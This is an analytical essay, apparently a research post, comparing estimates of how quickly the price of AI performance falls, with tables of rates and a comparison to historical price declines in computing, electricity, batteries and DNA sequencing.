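A quality-adjusted index is only as accurate as its measure of quality, so Zhu checked whether contamination had affected the benchmarks, concentrating on ten older ones that link early models to recent ones. Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark came out, because only the later models could have trained on its questions. This was impossible for seven of the ten, including MMLU and HellaSwag, because they are older than almost every model in the data and so had no earlier group for comparison.

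A second check compared models by year of release. If models from one year do better on a benchmark than their overall capability predicts, they may have seen its questions. Zhu could check nine benchmarks this way, and six showed such differences, even after allowing for scores close to the maximum. This isn't proof of contamination, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

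Zhu then removed the six benchmarks and recalculated everything. The ranking of models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the first version of the index fell 0.49 log points a year more slowly. In the revision, the effect depends on how the calculation treats uncertainty in capability. With two methods, the decline slows by 0.40 to 0.51 log points a year. With the method Zhu chose in advance, it slows by 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

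An index depends on the distances between models, so it can change even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. If removing a benchmark changes these to 1, 2 and 2.2, the order stays the same, but the improvement from the second model to the third is only a fifth as large. The index then makes a much smaller adjustment for the third model's higher quality.

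This correction can't simply be subtracted from Epoch's rate. Epoch doesn't combine scores into a capability scale, so the distances between models don't affect its result. Contamination affects Epoch's rate only when it helps a model reach a performance level.

### The rates side by side

| Source | Data cover | What the researchers priced | Annual fall | Log points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
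| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.54 |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | November 2021 to February 2025 | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold, median about 47-fold | 2.2 to 6.8, median 3.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run, adjusted for score | 4.7- to 11.7-fold | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Same study, algorithms only | April 2024 to November 2025 | The part left after competition and hardware | About 3-fold | About 1.2 |
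| *Cost-of-Pass* | Up to early 2025 | Cost of a correct answer | 3.2- and 24.5-fold | 1.2 and 3.2 |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Cost per task at a fixed level | 30-fold | 3.4 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token across the market | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |
| Zhu, same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token of each model | 1.07-fold | 0.07 |

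### Why Epoch's rate is so much higher than Zhu's

Epoch's rate of decline, 2.54 log points a year, is five times Zhu's revised rate of 0.51. The difference of 2.03 log points means that the factor by which Epoch's price falls each year is 7.6 times as large as Zhu's.

The different periods don't explain this. If the costs Epoch tracked had fallen by only 0.51 log points a year during Zhu's 18 months, they would have had to fall nearly 100-fold a year in the 18 months before that to produce Epoch's three-year average. The MIT estimates, which overlap both halves, are far lower than that. CatalystNeuro's 30-fold fall happened almost entirely during Zhu's period. When Zhu fitted a single regression from February 2024, the rate fell to 0.26.

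The choice of benchmarks explains at most part of the gap. Even the slower end of Epoch's range for game puzzles, a fall of 39% a quarter, is 1.98 log points a year, almost four times Zhu's rate. *Cost-of-Pass* found a much lower rate on AIME 2024, but it is still more than twice Zhu's. Removing the suspect benchmarks from Zhu's index widens the gap, because it lowers Zhu's rate.

Zhu's index also measures quality with benchmarks, and it counts every listing equally, however much customers use it, so it isn't necessarily closer to the work that buyers actually do. The difference between benchmarks and real work could explain why both studies differ from a company's experience, but not why they differ from each other.

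Nobody has measured how the price of real work done to a fixed standard changes over time, and benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to it. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Epoch also suspects that models below a certain size can't be good at long, varied tasks, however well their developers distil them. If so, the cheapest model with a given test score would often be a poor substitute for the expensive one it undercut.

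Following the cheapest model changes the measured fall in price. In the invented market, the cheapest price at a capability of 2 falls by 0.69 log points, while the market index falls by only 0.28. The effect is similar but smaller in the MIT data, where leaving out poor-value models adds 0.34 log points a year to the fall on GPQA Diamond and 0.51 on OTIS Mock AIME. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models in the index's own data, one version of the calculation gave 0.46 log points a year, slightly below the main result, and another gave 0.84, which closes about a sixth of the gap.

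Zhu's method for handling uncertain capability estimates may account for another 0.38 log points, the difference between 0.51 and 0.89. Even if this could be added to the largest effect of following the best-value models, more than one log point a year would remain unexplained.

Some of the remainder probably comes from models missing from Zhu's index. The index covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, so the test of the cheapest models left out most of them. If the missing models include many small, cheap ones, adding them could make the lowest prices in Zhu's index fall much faster.

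The number of tokens per question could be just as important. Across the market, reasoning models have increased token use, which should make cost per question fall more slowly than price per token. But for a buyer with a fixed target, cost per question may fall faster than price per token, because a better model needs less reasoning to reach the same score. From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost per question fell by 6.59 log points, of which about 3.1 came from lower token use. A measure based on price per token leaves out that part unless the capability estimates happen to capture it.

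One steep example can't show how common this is, and Zhu's withdrawn series was the only attempt to measure it across the market. Epoch's data could provide a better test. A researcher could recalculate each lowest-cost series with the same number of tokens for every model and see how much of the 13-fold fall remains. Repeating Zhu's regression on the 87 models would show how much the missing models matter.

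### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of using the best model has risen while the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. The exact rates are uncertain because the estimate uses only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, but the cost clearly rose on all three benchmarks.

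The cost of a fixed score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises, because a higher score can require far more computing. In the researchers' example, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but the next small improvement in performance takes 100 times as much inference. The best model then costs 10 times as much to run as the previous one did, while reaching the old score costs a tenth of what it used to.

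The same arithmetic implies that prices rise steeply with performance near the top. If the cost of last year's best score has fallen fivefold, and this year's best model costs three times what last year's did, then this year's best score costs 15 times as much as last year's does today. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test.

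On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending. Among the best-value models, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by 0.68 a year at a constant cost. Progress on the other two benchmarks depended less on spending. On OTIS Mock AIME, a model costing 10 cents to run reached about the same score as a $1 model had three months earlier.

Even if nobody moves to a better model, total spending rises whenever the quantity people buy grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the cost per question drops 13-fold and a company asks 20 times as many questions, its bill rises by 54%. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

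CatalystNeuro expects the same to happen with AI, because much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, requires running a good-enough model thousands of times. At 30 cents a paper, reading 10,000 papers would cost $3,000, and few people would bother. After a year at Epoch's rate, the same job would cost about $240. Someone who had never considered it might then pay for it, so the lower price would raise their spending from nothing to about $240.

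According to Stewart, near-daily AI use has more than doubled, and OpenAI's spending on AI coding has risen sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. This spending covers both training new models and serving customers, so it doesn't show how much more inference people are buying.

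## Comparing the rate with electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye report that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. They note that a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years if its price fell as fast as AI's.

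They write that this decline "seems to be" faster than that of any other transformative technology. The online description of Roodman's full report makes a stronger claim, that AI's price is falling faster than the prices of the other four "ever fell". The multiples can't support that by themselves, because they compare averages over long periods, and a technology whose price fell much more slowly than AI's on average could still have had a year when it fell faster.

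### Where the price histories come from

Roodman and Bye don't name the sources of the four histories in their summary, but TechSpot gives some of the dates and totals. Computing costs fell by a factor of hundreds of billions between 1940 and 2001. The computing data almost certainly come from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who studied a century and a half of computing. In his data, computing power per dollar grew by about 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, which compounds to a roughly 400-billion-fold increase. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, he measured the inflation-adjusted cost of a million standardized operations per second.

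Kris Wetterstrand of the US National Human Genome Research Institute compiled the usual record of DNA sequencing costs, which tracks the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025) uses this record from 2001 onwards. Epoch probably used it too, since TechSpot describes a cost curve covering more than two decades.

TechSpot puts the fall in battery costs at about 100-fold from 1991 to 2024. Duraisamy (2026), in *Ode to relentless engineering*, gives cell prices of thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage in the early 1990s and less than $100 in 2024. He adds that the fall could be from 10-fold to 100-fold, depending on the dates and on whether the prices are for single cells or finished packs. Epoch's figure is at the top of that range, which favours batteries in the comparison.

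The source of the electricity data is the hardest to trace. The investment firm BOND made a similar comparison in 2025 and took its electricity costs from a history of the American utility industry. Epoch may have used the same source, presumably with prices per kilowatt-hour.

### What "18 times faster" means

Epoch calculated the multiples by dividing AI's annual rate of change, in log points, by the other technology's rate. The 100-fold fall for batteries is 4.61 log points over 33 years, or 0.14 a year. AI's price fell by 2.54 log points a year (2.56 if the annual fall is exactly 13-fold), which is 18 times the battery rate. Nordhaus's 55% a year for computing is 0.44 log points, which gives a multiple of 5.8 that rounds to Epoch's six.

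Epoch can't have calculated the multiples by dividing the annual factors. AI became 13 times cheaper each year and batteries 1.15 times cheaper, which would give batteries a multiple of 11. The annual factor for any falling price is above 1, so dividing 13 by it always gives less than 13, and no technology could have a multiple of 18 or 54.

Working backwards from the published multiples gives an approximate rate for each technology:

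| Technology | Epoch's multiple | Log points a year | Fall per year | Multiple from dividing annual factors | A $50,000 price after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 7 | $14,000 |
| Computing | 6 | 0.42 | 35% | 8.5 | $21,000 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 11 | $38,000 |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.047 | 4.6% | 12 | $46,000 |

DNA sequencing took a year to become about 47% cheaper, and AI took three months, so AI's price fell four times as fast. The price of electricity took 54 years to fall as much as AI's falls in one year. At electricity's rate, a price falls about 110-fold in a century.

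Log points are the better choice here because the result doesn't depend on the unit of time. In a quarter, AI's price falls 1.9-fold and electricity's falls 1.01-fold. Dividing these factors gives a multiple of 1.9, whereas dividing the annual factors gave 12. In log points, the multiple is 54 for both periods.

AI's price has fallen faster than computing's, but by less in total. It fell about 2,000-fold over the three years of benchmark measurements, at the headline rate of 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would take ten and a half years, including those three, to match the fall in computing's price between 1940 and 2001.

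### How the period changes the multiple

The comparison with computing depends heavily on which years are used. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computing improved only slightly in the century before the Second World War, perhaps tenfold, and that progress then accelerated sharply. AI Impacts, using his data, puts the improvement in the 1980s and 1990s at about tenfold every four years. The table compares AI's rate of 2.54 log points a year with computing's rate over four periods.

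| Period for computing | Improvement per dollar | Log points a year | AI's multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Century before the Second World War | About 10-fold in total | 0.02 | About 110 |
| Since 1900 | 30–35% a year | 0.26–0.30 | 8.5 to 9.7 |
| 1940 to 2001 | 55% a year | 0.44 | 5.8 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 10-fold every four years | 0.58 | 4.4 |

Epoch's choice of 1940 as the start date raises computing's average rate, because it leaves out the earlier decades, when costs fell more slowly. The end date of 2001 probably makes little difference to the multiple, though it omits a quarter of a century of better chips. *Progress of computing* (2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to the processors of recent decades for this reason. If computing kept getting 30% cheaper each year after 2001, the estimate that *The Price of Progress* used for hardware, the average decline since 1940 would be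 0.42 log points a year, and AI's rate would be 6.1 times that.

Ending the electricity series in 1973 also seems to favor electricity in the comparison. The oil crisis began that year, and fuel became much more expensive. If electricity prices had stayed level from 1973 to 2026, their average fall over the whole period would be 0.031 log points a year, and AI's rate would be about 80 times electricity's instead of 54 times.

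Inflation could instead lower the electricity multiple. Roodman and Bye don't say whether they adjusted the prices for inflation. If they didn't, and general inflation was 2% a year, electricity's real price fell by about 0.067 log points a year and AI's multiple is 38. The adjustment matters because 2% is large relative to electricity's 4.6% annual fall, though it barely changes AI's rate.

The short AI series is more sensitive than the longer computing series to mistakes in individual prices. If the true final price in a three-year series is twice the recorded one, the annual fall drops from 13-fold to 10-fold. The same mistake in the computing series would change its rate by about 0.01 log points a year. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts the total improvement since manual computing between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard.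 Over 150 years, that 45-fold difference comes to only 0.025 log points a year. According to 爱范儿, Epoch has warned that three years of data can't describe every trend precisely.

AI is also at a different stage of its history. Epoch's 13-fold average includes performance levels that models had only just reached, whose prices fall fastest, while the electricity series follows one product for a century. A more cautious comparison would use only the rate for levels two years old, a fall of 32% a quarter or 1.54 log points a year. The cost of AI would then be falling 2.4 times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, 3.6 times as fast as computing, 11 times as fast as batteries and 33 times as fast as electricity. These multiples are about 40% smaller than those based on the 13-fold average.

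Two years is a short time, though, and nobody knows how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls after ten. The older technologies may also have had steep early falls that nobody recorded. Roodman and Bye concede this jokingly, regretting the lack of good data on the price of the wheel just after its invention. BOND cautions that the first year in its comparison is the first year with data, which isn't necessarily the year the technology appeared.

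### The fastest years of the older technologies

The cost of computing fell fastest over a long stretch in the 1980s and 1990s, when it took four years to drop tenfold. AI's price falls by more than that in one year. Duraisamy reports that the cost of electric car battery packs fell about 90% between 2008 and 2023. That is 0.15 log points a year, which would make AI's rate of decline about 17 times that of batteries.

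DNA sequencing is the most likely exception. Its cost fell abruptly after 2007 as laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. To match AI's average annual rate, the cost of sequencing a genome would have to fall 13-fold in 12 months, as much as it fell in four years on average. That is plausible when a new kind of machine replaces an old one, so sequencing may well have beaten AI's average rate for a year, which would make "ever fell" wrong.

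Beating AI's average rate over three years would be much harder, because the cost of sequencing a genome would have to fall about 2,000-fold, which is around 60% of its entire two-decade fall on a log scale. AI's lead is therefore more secure over its whole measured period than over any single year.

Yearly data can hide the fastest 12-month fall in cost. Our World in Data keeps one sequencing cost per year, from September or October. If the cost fell fastest from one spring to the next, the yearly figures would split that fall across two periods and make both look slower. A researcher checking the claim should use all the available dates.

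Comparing the best year for DNA sequencing with an average year for AI would also be unfair. The price of a performance level falls about 75-fold a year when models have only just reached it, and sequencing would need a far more extreme year to beat that than to beat AI's average. So even if the price of an older technology once fell faster than AI's average rate, AI could still have the fastest peak rate.

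### What one unit buys

A kilowatt-hour supplied in 1900 contained the same energy as one supplied in 1973. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond is also a fixed standard, but its value to a buyer is much less clear, and there is no obvious way to convert it into a score on chess puzzles. According to 虎嗅网, Epoch acknowledges in its report that different capabilities aren't naturally comparable. Roodman and Bye also call benchmarks an imperfect guide to how AI's price compares with the prices of other technologies.

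Even with a perfect benchmark, the comparison with electricity would be imperfect, because people buy electricity to get light, heat or motion, and a correct answer is more like the light than the electricity. The price of light can fall faster than the price of a kilowatt-hour because lamps improve too. If lamps had become ten times as efficient over the century to 1973, the price of light would have fallen by 0.07 log points a year, compared with 0.047 for electricity. AI's rate of decline would then be 36 times that of light, rather than 54 times that of electricity. A token is a closer match for a kilowatt-hour, and its price has fallen much more slowly than the price of a fixed score.

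Computing is a fairer comparison because Nordhaus measured the price of performance. *Progress of computing* treats computation itself as what buyers value, following the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued that people want what goods do for them rather than the goods themselves. Nordhaus found that prices fell markedly faster on this measure than in official statistics.

The price per kilowatt-hour of storage leaves out improvements such as longer battery life. If a battery sold in 2024 lasted for four times as many charges as one sold in 1991, the cost of each kilowatt-hour delivered over its life would have fallen 400-fold instead of 100-fold. AI's multiple of the battery rate would then drop from 18 to 14.

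Subsidies could also distort the comparison. Nils Lehr objects that investors are covering companies' losses, which he thinks is true only of AI. But even if the underlying cost of AI had fallen only 8-fold a year and growing subsidies explained the rest of the drop, it would still have fallen 3.3 times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 4.9 times as fast as the cost of computing.

The choice between the cheapest price and the average price matters more. Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while a national electricity price is normally an average over what customers pay, and most of them couldn't choose their supplier. An equivalent electricity series would follow the cheapest utility in the country at each date. Zhu's index of the whole AI market is closer to an average. On that measure, the price of AI has fallen only slightly faster than the price of computing,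 and the rate of decline for DNA sequencing is between the 0.73 log points a year in the index's first version and the 0.51 in its revision.
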